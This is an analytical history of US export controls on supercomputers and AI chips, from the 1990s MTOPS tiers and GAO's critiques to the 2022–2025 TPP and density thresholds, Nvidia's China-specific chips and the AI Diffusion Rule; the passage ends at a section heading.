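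Officials said they merged Tier 2 into Tier 1 because Tier 2 countries posed no proliferation or security threat to the United States. Only three months earlier, they had published a limit of 45,000 MTOPS for the same countries. The merger placed Burma, Somalia and Liberia under the same rules as Japan and Britain. It also removed the limit for Hong Kong, through which Sun's server had reached a Chinese military institute in 1997. A dealer there still needed permission to re-export an American computer to China, but could now import one of any speed without a licence.

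In October 2000, the United States stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers in Tier 3. Officials judged that improved processors, circuit boards and operating systems, available worldwide, had made eight-processor computers as easy to obtain as four-processor ones. Buyers working on nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes still needed a licence, as did military buyers covered by certain other rules. But sellers no longer had to decide whether a buyer such as a Chinese transport company belonged to the army.

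That had been the hardest part of the 1996 rule to apply, so the change made compliance easier. It also removed the only distinction the tier system itself made between buyers. By spring 2001, the four tiers had become three groups of countries: one with no limit, one with a single limit and one under embargo. China, Russia, India and Israel were still together in the middle group.

### GAO's objections to the official reasons

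The 1998 Act required the President to justify each new notice level to Congress. His report had to cover the extent to which computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries, all their potential militarily significant uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO reviewed these reports from 1999 to 2002 and found each one inadequate.

The President's July 1999 report rested on the claim that computers below the new levels were so widely available as to be uncontrollable. GAO could not test this claim because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", and the administration did not explain how it had applied the terms. There was reason to doubt the claim for eight-processor computers in particular. They had been on the market only since that summer, and three of the largest sellers said that customers had to return to the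 company for modifications before adding a processor. The report cited German and Japanese manufacturers as foreign competitors, but both countries had their own export controls.

The Defense Department replied that companies would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions. GAO countered with an industry forecast of about 550,000 four-processor systems and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor systems in 2000. These figures refute the department's number but hardly support GAO's suggestion that the machines might be controllable. Manufacturers had estimated for Goodman and colleagues in 1995 that a model became hard to track once several thousand were in use, if not sooner, so even 100,000 a year would be far too many to track.

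GAO recommended that the Commerce Department define both terms. Commerce replied that the terms required judgment and that it would explore whether definitions would be useful when it worked with Congress on a new export control law. The Defense Department did not comment on the recommendation. Some judgment is unavoidable, but Commerce could at least have stated how many machines, sold through what channels, it would consider too many.

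In testimony to the Senate in February 2000, Harold Johnson of GAO compared the new limits with the computers used for known military work. Designers of the Joint Strike Fighter had used computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which Russian and Chinese military buyers could now import without a licence. The next increase for military buyers, to 12,500 MTOPS, would remove the licence requirement for computers of 8,000 to 9,000 MTOPS, which American engineers used to develop infrared tracking for ships. Submarine designers used a computer of about 21,000 MTOPS, just above the new civilian limit of 20,000. Eight months later, the limit rose to 28,000 for both civilian and military buyers, so that computer no longer needed a licence either.

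GAO returned to the subject in December 2000. The 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's August report covered only 22. The Defense Department officials who wrote that part said they lacked the resources to do their own study. They had taken their material from three of the ten categories in the 1998 study.

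The number 172 overstates the stakes, since the 1998 study warned that an application listed at a given speed did not necessarily need a computer that fast. Many of the 172 would have run on slower machines already free of controls. The 47 applications between the old and new civilian limits are more relevant, though even some of those may have needed less speed. Still, the Act required the President to address all such uses, and the officials had the list.

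In its reports of 2000, the administration argued that most Tier 2 and Tier 3 countries had little experience with military computing and were unlikely to divert fast computers to it. It acknowledged that Russia and China had the expertise to use them for submarines and advanced aircraft, but it did not discuss the consequences for security, and it did not mention India. Defense officials said they had based the reassuring statements on the 1998 study, although that study had reported lacking the information to judge this.

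In 1999 and 2000, the Commerce and Defense departments both argued that computers of every speed had military uses, so no limit could separate harmless machines from dangerous ones. The Defense Department called the range of military applications that benefit from fast computers "almost ubiquitous". Both departments thought the real danger was that American manufacturers might lose the lead that the armed forces depended on. When GAO recommended in December 2000 that the Defense Department work out countermeasures, the Commerce Department replied that the best one was to keep the American military supplied with the latest technology.

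This is a serious argument against choosing limits by military use. But it does not answer Congress's question about what Russia or China would gain from computers between the old and new limits. It also requires evidence that export licences threatened the industry's lead. GAO found none in the President's report, and noted that Tier 3 accounted for a small share of exports.

GAO also asked for a panel of experts to reconsider the whole system of computer controls. The Energy Department agreed. Commerce and Defense said agencies were already studying the matter, but could not document any study when GAO asked. In March 2001 GAO judged the increase to 85,000 "not adequately justified" either.

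Congress was partly responsible for the reliance on forecasts. Because a new notice level could take effect only after six months, officials had to set it for the computers that would be on sale by then. The August 2000 figure was based on an eight-processor machine due in early 2001, when the new notice level would begin to apply. The delay does not excuse the administration for omitting the security analysis, which did not require a market forecast.

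### The Itanium servers and the 190,000 limit

In August 2001 a trade group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, asked the government to raise the limit again. Industry representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take sales, particularly in China, if the limit did not rise. The administration's December 2001 report to Congress named ten companies as producers of such servers.

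GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making one. The others planned to wait until 2003 or later, or not to introduce one at all, because they saw too little software and too small a market for such powerful machines. Hewlett-Packard, the chip's biggest supporter among computer makers, had no server with more than 16 Itanium processors, according to IT World Canada. A market research firm found that nobody had shipped a 32-processor Itanium server in the first three months of 2002.

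The Commerce Department could have checked the forecast with a formal study of foreign availability, but its officials said they had not because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials added that the department lacked the resources. In 1999 the limits had lagged behind machines already on sale, but in 2002 the limit was higher than the performance of almost every machine the ten companies sold with this chip.

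The immediate effect of the mistake was probably small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for sales to China. Keeping the old limit for another year would have meant perhaps a few dozen applications, and Japan, the other main exporter, had sold no such systems to China, Russia or India in 2001. The warning about lost sales was therefore weak. But because officials approved nearly every application, licensing did little to restrict China's access either, apart from whatever conditions they attached.

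GAO also reported that computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. The limit exceeded even the 120,000 MTOPS that Goodman and colleagues had estimated for a future towed sonar array. GAO argued that the President's report should therefore have assessed the effects on national security, and found it hard to understand how the Commerce Department could still say it was seeking to control the computers of greatest strategic importance. The State Department concluded instead that weapons designers could already do nearly all their work on uncontrolled machines, though it might take slightly longer. The 98 percent figure is a weak guide to what the increase released from control, because it does not show how much of the work needed more than the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS.

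The Commerce Department defended its review as thorough but conceded that the market "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated". It added that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to remove controls on computers. Still, the United States had raised its threshold alone while the other members' control level remained at 28,000, and State Department officials feared that this would make agreement on other goods harder. The Defense Department did not address the findings and said it was reviewing computer controls, including other ways to measure performance.

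The State Department accepted several of GAO's criticisms but still thought that governments could no longer control fast computers, because buyers could link slower ones to do almost all of the same work. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that linked computers did not match a single fast machine. The departments thus disagreed on the point that mattered most for the 190,000 limit once the Itanium forecast had failed.

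## Clustered computers and the replacement of MTOPS, 2000 onwards

A cluster of ordinary computers can match a single fast one on some problems but not others. The computers share one job over a network. A programmer divides the job into parts, one for each machine, and the machines send each other intermediate results as needed. A machine that needs a result from another has to wait for it.

Suppose a calculation takes one computer 100 hours. For N computers,

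time = 100/N + time spent exchanging data

A job that takes one computer 100 hours would take fifty computers two hours if they never had to exchange data. If exchanging data adds two hours, the job takes four, the same as with 25 computers that exchange nothing. A hundred computers would need one hour for the arithmetic and still at least two for the exchange, so doubling the number of computers raises the speed by a third at most. Adding more computers can never bring the total below the two hours needed for the exchange.

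Export controls missed clusters because they applied to each machine separately. In August 2000 a buyer in China could order twenty personal computers of about 3,500 MTOPS, each far below the Tier 3 limit of 28,000, and their ratings would add up to 70,000. The CTP formula did not cover computers joined by an ordinary network, so the cluster had no official rating.

### GAO's findings of December 2000

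That December, GAO called the control system ineffective. It reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the new limit. The figure came from a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had confirmed it. GAO also printed a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a Tier 3 country. The photograph shows that Indian scientists could build a cluster, but GAO gave no rating for its speed.

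Livermore's analysts estimated that linking computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, but they found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers. If that ratio holds for machines of equal rating, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster performed like a single computer rated at about 23,000 MTOPS, which anyone in Tier 3 could already buy without a licence. GAO itself warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, so its comparison of 70,000 with 28,000 exaggerates the gap. The conclusion still holds for problems that divide easily, because a buyer could keep adding machines without seeking permission.

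Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that clusters were also harder to run than to build. A computing centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines, disks and archives. Manufacturers of large computers supplied software for this, and without it staff had to do the work by hand. Livermore's analysts thought the extra work would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

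Some problems did not suit clusters. Specialists told GAO that these included calculations that could not be divided into parts and battlefield tasks that needed an immediate answer. A limit on single machines could still be effective for such work. In his August 2000 report to Congress, President Clinton acknowledged that a few such applications existed but did not name them, so the report did not show what the remaining controls could still protect.

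GAO's other main finding concerned the MTOPS rating. In December 1997, officials, manufacturers and academics met under the Defense Department's auspices to judge whether MTOPS was still adequate, and found that a machine's delivered performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two because designs varied so much. That is a larger factor than either of the two increases in the Tier 3 civilian limit in 2000, from 12,300 to 20,000 MTOPS and then to 28,000. The group still considered MTOPS effective for a single computing element. By 2000, government and industry experts no longer considered it adequate for whole computers either, mainly because it did not measure how fast a machine moved data.

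### The alternatives

GAO collected twelve ideas for repairing or replacing the system. The last was for the Defense Department to prepare countermeasures to whatever other countries did with fast computers. The other eleven would have changed the controls:

| Idea | What it would have improved | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count processors | Faster chips would not force a change in the limit | No agreed definition of a processor |
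| Measure power dissipation | Little; Japan already used the measure for environmental purposes | Equally fast machines scored differently in different cases |
| Use a benchmark program | Would measure delivered speed | The result changed with the operating system |
| Tie the limit to sales | The limit would follow the market | Doubtful data, and no link to national security |
| Tie the limit to the Top 500 list | A public, testable measure without sudden jumps | No link to national security here either |
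| Rate a machine at its highest upgrade | Buyers could not add processors to escape the limit | Owners could still link machines or fit later chips |
| Monitor machines remotely | Officials could follow a computer after delivery | The owner could tamper with the monitor |
| Control software | Could restrict clusters as well as single machines | Much of it was free online or sold in huge numbers |
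| Control network equipment | Would restrict clusters directly | Many countries made it |
| Raise the limit to the level of clusters | Would end the inconsistency between clusters and single machines | No repeatable way to choose the level |
| Measure the flow of data between processor and memory | Would separate traditional supercomputers from ordinary machines | Still under study |

The Commerce Department's technical committee had examined only the first three. It rejected power dissipation and suggested further study of a benchmark called Linpack, which might suit machines of 100,000 MTOPS and above. To use Linpack, however, an exporter would have to know which operating system the customer planned to run. Company representatives doubted that the industry would ever agree on a benchmark, and thought designers could get around whichever one the government chose.

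Counting processors would have been simpler, but the limit would not have been permanent. Officials treated an eight-processor computer as ordinary in 2000 and a 32-processor one as ordinary by 2002, so they would have had to raise a limit on processors too. They would also have had to make exceptions for unusually powerful single processors.

Sandia National Laboratory worked out the sales index in some detail. Every six months, or when industry asked, the Commerce Department would identify the American processors that had gone into mass production in the previous 180 days. It would then set the limit at a multiple of one such processor's performance. A company would have to sell perhaps 100 or 500 of a new computer in the United States, and possibly in Tier 1, before it could export the model freely to other tiers. This would probably have prevented the mistake over Itanium servers in 2002.

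The Top 500 ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year. The government could have required licences for machines faster than the one ranked 500th, or 100th, and the limit would have risen as computers improved, without any new forecast. But a machine's rank, like its sales figures, does not show what a weapons laboratory could do with it.

Remote monitoring had a similar weakness, because officials could not learn from a monitoring device what the computer was calculating, even if the owner cooperated. Manufacturers also feared that foreign customers would avoid American machines fitted with one.

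The Defense Department was beginning to look at software that would run on only one type of machine, or destroy itself if somebody altered it. Most officials and company representatives thought the software the government could control was already secret, under export control or closely held by its owner. The director of a Defense Department computing program partly disagreed, because some commercial software already needed a new key from the seller each year.

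The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that the alternative measures had all raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. This is a fair account of the technical objections, but the government never compared the costs and benefits of the twelve ideas, although GAO had asked it to.

In practice the Clinton administration soon adopted one of them. At a March 2001 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (*High Performance Computer Export Controls*, 2001), Stephen Lord of GAO explained how the administration had set the 85,000 MTOPS limit that January. Defense officials had projected what Tier 3 countries could achieve with clusters by the end of the year, and the administration had raised the limit to that level. GAO had not examined the assumptions behind the projection in detail.

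### The 2001 reports and the case for keeping MTOPS

In 2001, two expert bodies recommended abolishing MTOPS, as McLoughlin and Fergusson describe. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered existing controls on software more reliable. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that "neither MTOPS nor any other parameter" could measure a system's performance adequately, because computers increasingly worked in networks. The center also wanted to end the Cold War controls on high-performance computers. President Clinton had also opposed hardware controls that January, but said the 1998 Act obliged him to keep them.

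Susan Westin of GAO told the senators that nobody had yet identified or developed the new software controls that were supposed to replace limits on hardware. She agreed that MTOPS was outdated, but denied that the United States should therefore do without any measure or controls. Senator Fred Thompson asked why, if nothing was controllable, the government did not sell computers to Libya and Syria as well. He thought that reasonable restrictions could at least slow other countries down. This is a good argument for restricting machines that few companies make and that need the maker's support, but a much weaker one for restricting personal computers.

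Senator Robert Bennett gave an example that involved no exports. Juno Online Services, an internet provider, had announced that it might run large calculations on its subscribers' computers while their screen savers were on. The company said that together these computers could form the world's fastest supercomputer, and Bennett wondered whether Saddam Hussein might connect to it. The threat was smaller than it sounded, because computers on home internet connections exchange data slowly and so suit only problems with nearly independent parts. A weapons laboratory would also have had to send its work to thousands of strangers.

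Defenders of MTOPS argued that the government could raise the limit as technology advanced, and that a single scale gave officials and companies common terms. Without a clear alternative, they preferred an imperfect measure to none. An exporter does need a number it can calculate before a sale, and most of the alternatives did not supply one. But if a measure ranks machines in the wrong order, the government may release the more dangerous one and hold back the other.

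### Free processors and a law that stayed

In January 2003 the Bush administration eased export controls on general-purpose microprocessors, following a change the Wassenaar Arrangement had made to its list a year earlier. Civilian buyers in China and Russia could now import chips of any speed without a licence, but military buyers still needed one. Sellers therefore had to distinguish between civilian and military buyers again, a duty the government had largely lifted for whole computers in October 2000.

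The limits on computers did not change. In May 2003 the House voted against repealing the 1998 computer provisions, so the President still had to justify every new limit to Congress. By 2004 most new desktop computers had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the ratings of 16 to 32 of them added up to about the Tier 3 limit of 190,000.

Officials tried to count machines together when a buyer expanded an existing system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* gives the example of a customer who had a system of 69,000 MTOPS and wanted to add 140,000. The exporter had to enter the total of 209,000 on the licence application, even though neither part exceeded the limit alone. This could work for an upgrade that the seller knew about, but not for a customer who bought desktops from several dealers and linked them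 later.

### Weighted teraflops

In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments ran benchmark tests and reviewed what their own programmes required. The review found that the United States could still control expensive special-order systems, particularly vector computers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, while a scalar processor works through them one by one.

CTP hardly distinguished between these machines and ordinary ones. It also counted the short-number arithmetic that cheap chips use for sound and video, which overstated their scientific performance by up to a factor of two. In April 2005, the United States proposed a new limit under a different formula, and Wassenaar Arrangement members adopted both that December.

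The new measure is adjusted peak performance (APP), in weighted teraflops (WT):

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second (teraflops). W is a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how the two kinds of computer compared over a range of applications.

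Suppose a machine has 100 processors, each capable of 10 billion operations per second, for a peak of 1 teraflops. It rates 0.3 WT with ordinary processors and 0.9 WT with vector processors. The first limit for Tier 3 was 0.75 WT, so a Chinese university could import the ordinary machine without a licence but not the vector machine. In unweighted terms, the limit was 2.5 teraflops for ordinary computers and about 0.83 teraflops for vector computers.

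APP was easier to calculate than CTP, but the bureau seems to have made a mistake in its own example. It gave 0.0384 WT for one Itanium chip with two cores running at 4 GHz. An Itanium core can complete four of the relevant operations per cycle, so the chip would reach

2 × 4 × 4 billion = 32 billion operations per second = 0.032 teraflops

0.032 × 0.3 = 0.0096 WT

The published figure is exactly four times as high, which fits a machine with four such chips. If this was an error, it had consequences, because the Wassenaar members based their 0.04 WT limit for software and technology on manufacturers' projections of this kind.

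The new formula also relaxed the controls considerably. To convert smaller limits elsewhere in the regulations, the bureau took a chip with the old rating, calculated its APP and rounded up, so 6,500 MTOPS became 0.0015 WT. At that rate, the 32 Itanium chips behind the 190,000 MTOPS limit, rated at 6,500 each, total 0.048 WT. A machine would need 500 of them to reach the new limit of 0.75 WT, so the limit for ordinary servers had risen roughly fifteenfold. This is only an estimate because no exact conversion exists. In the bureau's own table, 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT, while 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT.

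Few exporters were still applying for licences by then. The bureau expected the change to cut computer licence applications by about 90 percent, or six fewer applications over the next six months.

The 1998 Act had named CTP as the measure, and McLoughlin and Fergusson thought Congress might have to approve a new one. Instead, the President reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April, after the 60-day wait the Act now required.

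GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) repeated an earlier complaint that the President's report had not fully addressed the three points required by the 1998 Act, so Congress did not learn the full implications of the change. The new limit had a better technical basis than earlier ones, because officials had tested machines and considered what Tier 3 countries could build, including Chinese clusters on the Top 500 list. But the increase was larger than any before it, so Congress had more reason to ask what Russia or China could do with the machines it released from control.

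### The limits since 2006

In 2001 and 2002 the United States raised its limits ahead of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but since then it has mainly moved in step with them. The 1998 Act still slows the process. Wassenaar members agreed on a higher limit for computers in December 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) adopted many of that meeting's other decisions but held back the one on computers until the President had reported to Congress. He reported on 7 February 2011, and the Bureau's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) raised the limit that June, 18 months after the agreement. Most of that delay came before the report reached Congress, and the compulsory wait accounts for only two months of it.

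Later increases generally took less time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) raised the limit about seven months after the members agreed to it. The members agreed on another increase in 2015. The President reported it to Congress on 1 June 2016, and the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) followed in September. In February 2023 the bureau carried out decisions from December 2021, but the Federal Register notice excluded the computer entry from the general effective date.

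When a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, American rules treat it as an export. In 2006 a company could share technology for using computers of up to 0.75 WT with a Tier 3 national without an individual licence, the same limit as for the computers themselves. By December 2025 the technology limit was 140 WT, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a 187-fold increase in under 20 years. It had doubled about every 31 months, half as fast as the Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers between 1996 and 2002.

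Links between processors still complicate the rules. In October 2023 the bureau raised one of the limits for software and technology from 15 to 24 WT. It explained in the Federal Register that manufacturers now built processors with connections that let up to eight processors work as a group with consistent memory.

### The tiers today

Two of the original four computer tiers still exist. Officials merged Tier 2 into Tier 1 in 2001, and in 2006 they dropped the name Tier 4 and listed the embargoed countries individually. As of December 2025, the licence exception covers computers of any speed going to Tier 1 countries but no computers going to Tier 3 countries, so exports to Tier 3 countries need an individual licence if the computer is above the general limit on the control list.

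Tier 3 has 50 members, the same number as in January 1996. It still includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Saudi Arabia, along with Andorra and Vanuatu. Iraq, Libya and Sudan have moved from Tier 4 to Tier 3. Burma was in Tier 1 in 2006 and is now in Tier 3, which shows that officials sometimes tighten controls on a country. Somalia and Liberia remain in Tier 1. The lists still use the names Swaziland and "The Former Yugoslav Republic of" Macedonia, which those countries gave up in 2018 and 2019.

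Exporters applying to send a high-performance computer to Tier 3 must still submit a security safeguard plan signed by the end user, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a trade information site, checked in August 2026. For the list of Tier 3 countries, the regulation refers them to paragraph (c)(1) of the section on the licence exception, but that paragraph lists the Tier 1 countries. The bureau gave the same wrong reference when it introduced the requirement in its present form in April 2006.

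## Performance thresholds and country tiers for AI chips, 2022 to January 2025

Weighted teraflops, the unit the United States adopted in 2006, count only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. Programs that train and run AI models mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a chip can be very fast at AI and still have a low rating. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 7 October, set a separate limit for single chips and also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. The older limit on whole computers stayed in force.

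The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly rely on older chips made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said such chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons.

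Unlike the 1996 rule, the new one had no exemption for civilian buyers. The bureau explained that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military research, had made it much harder to identify sales with purely civilian uses.

### The two conditions of October 2022

The rule covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

1. Its processing rate, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800.
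2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up all its connections in both directions.

The law firm Covington (2022) noted that the second condition also covered slower chips that a user could program to reach that speed. The licence requirement applied only to China, and officials would normally refuse applications, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

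Officials included the speed of the links because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange results. Chips with fast links are especially suited to this, as Fortune (2023) explained. The MTOPS formula of the 1990s had given no extra credit for links above 20 megabytes per second, an omission the new test corrected. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could escape it by lowering whichever figure mattered less to its customers.

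Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made the A800 for China with a slower link than its A100. The A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit, while the A800 ran at 400, according to a Reuters report carried by FX Empire. Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit, and that production had begun in the third quarter of 2022. That was before the rule appeared, so the company probably already knew where the limit would be. An initial government ban in August had put about $400 million of Nvidia's quarterly sales at risk.

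In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a similar variant of its newer H100. In an early report, the hardware site TechPowerUp put the link speed of one version at 300 gigabytes per second, half that of the corresponding H100.

A slower link costs less than it might seem. Suppose a training run on A100s spends four-fifths of its time calculating and one-fifth exchanging data, and the two do not overlap. On A800s the exchange takes 1.5 times as long, so the whole run takes

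0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1

times as long. A buyer could make up for a delay of 10 percent with somewhat more chips or a little patience. The bureau reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it wrote that chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours stricter controls, cites this as a result of acting slowly, because the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. The 2022 rule evidently made training harder for Chinese companies but did not prevent it.

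### Total processing performance and performance density

On 17 October 2023 the bureau announced new limits. Most of the rule took effect on 17 November, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October to stop exporting the H800 at once. The rule replaced the first condition with a clearer measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, of a calculation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count this calculation as two operations. The exporter can therefore usually get the TPP by multiplying the rate on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together. If it works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers advertise higher speeds for some chips that can skip zeros,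 but the exporter has to use the rate without this shortcut.

The new formula resolved commenters' complaint that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation". It also weights operations on short numbers less than CTP did, since halving the bit length halves the weight of each operation. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both.

The second new measure is performance density:

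performance density = TPP / applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Its area is in square millimetres and includes only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. The two measures together determined what an exporter had to do before a sale to China:

| Rating of the chip | Chips for data centres | Other chips, such as gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
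| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Advance notice |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,799, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Exempt |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,799, density of 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice | Exempt |
| TPP of 1,600 to 2,399, density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice | Exempt |

The bureau and other agencies had 25 days after advance notice to examine a sale, compared with ten under the 1998 Act. The exporter could not use the exception unless they approved the sale.

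Density matters because a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia's specifications for the main data-centre version of the H100 give 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip's die is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Splitting it into four would give each part a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800. But each part would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence. To get below 1,600, where no limit applies, the designer would have to split the chip into ten, and the buyer would then have to link ten times as many chips.

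The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the rule removed link speed from the test. The bureau told a commenter that it had retained this parameter, but the chip entry in the same notice contains no such limit.

Dropping the link speed brought in a different kind of product. The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games. By Nvidia's specifications it reaches about 330 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so

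TPP = 330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

The card already scored above 4,800 in 2022, but the first rule did not cover it because it has no fast link to other chips. The second rule required exporters to notify the government before selling it to China. To spare consumer products, the bureau had exempted chips outside data centres, but only those below 4,800. As with the Power Mac G4 in 1999, a consumer product had exceeded a limit aimed at much larger systems.

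The table compares the chips under both rules. The TPP figures follow from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | Below 600 | Free | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | No dedicated link | Free | Advance notice |
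| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to countries that the United States lists for national security, missile or arms-embargo reasons, apart from a number of close partners. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Officials would generally approve sales to the newly covered countries unless the country was under an arms embargo (Country Group D:5) or the buyer's parent company was based in one that was, as with a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai.

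Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) described the new limits as a signal to chip designers not to develop a fast chip for the Chinese market, because the rules would be tightened to cover it. Nvidia nevertheless kept developing chips for that market.

### The H20 and its memory

By November 2023 analysts were already describing new Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market under the new limits. The most important was the H20. The Institute for Progress gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 at 16 bits, and both give the same result:

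296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's performance score of 2,368 is 32 below the limit of 2,400. Its density also had to stay below 3.2, so it needed more than 740 square millimetres of silicon (2,368 / 3.2). Nvidia used a die the size of the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, and switched off much of it, for a density of about 2.9. The density limit restricted small, efficient chips, but it could not stop a company from selling a large chip with most of its arithmetic units disabled.

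The A800 kept the A100's full arithmetic speed but had slower links. For the H20, Nvidia instead kept the H100's fast links, which no longer counted under the rules, and cut TPP by about 85 percent. The H20 also had more and faster memory than the H100, and neither TPP nor performance density takes memory into account.

Memory speed matters most for inference, the running of a finished model. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. For a single user, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Nvidia's specifications give the H20 a memory speed of 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 3,350. If a model occupies 70 gigabytes, the upper limits are

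H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 pieces of text per second

H100: 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 pieces per second

The H20 is about 19 percent faster than the H100, which agrees with the Institute for Progress's figure of 20 percent for inference. But when a chip serves many users at once, it reads the weights once for all of them and does more arithmetic per read, which favours the H100. The H100 is also much better for initial training.

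Inference became more important after officials wrote the limits. Reasoning models produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and developers use inference to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The Institute for Progress therefore proposed adding memory speed to the limits, or controlling any data-centre chip that contains the kind of fast memory already export-controlled when sold separately.

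By April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about $16 billion of H20s, or some 1.3 million chips. The Institute for Progress argued that an existing rule forbade the sale. The rule banned exports for any Chinese "supercomputer", meaning a system of 200 or more petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) in 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. By the institute's calculation, about 2,700 H20s would reach this level, so the buyers would have needed almost 500 separate clusters to comply.

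The calculation uses a rate of 74 teraflops per chip, which is for a less precise number format. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit rate of 44 teraflops, the limit would be about 4,500 chips, but the companies would still have needed nearly 300 clusters, so the argument holds at either rate. Soon afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had objected to the exports on these grounds.

### The three country groups of January 2025

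The 2023 rule required licences mainly for countries that worried the United States. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for the fastest chips to the whole world, with exceptions by country, and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Just before that date, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025), so the limits below never applied in practice.

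| Group | Members | Treatment of the fastest chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence for local buyers whose parent company is also based in the group |
| Middle | All other countries, about 120 | Licences generally approved up to a cap for each country |
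| Bottom | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China and Russia | Licences generally denied |

The count of about 120 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). The location of a company's headquarters mattered as much as the chips' destination, so a Chinese company's data centre in Germany fell under the rules for China.

### The country cap and the ways around it

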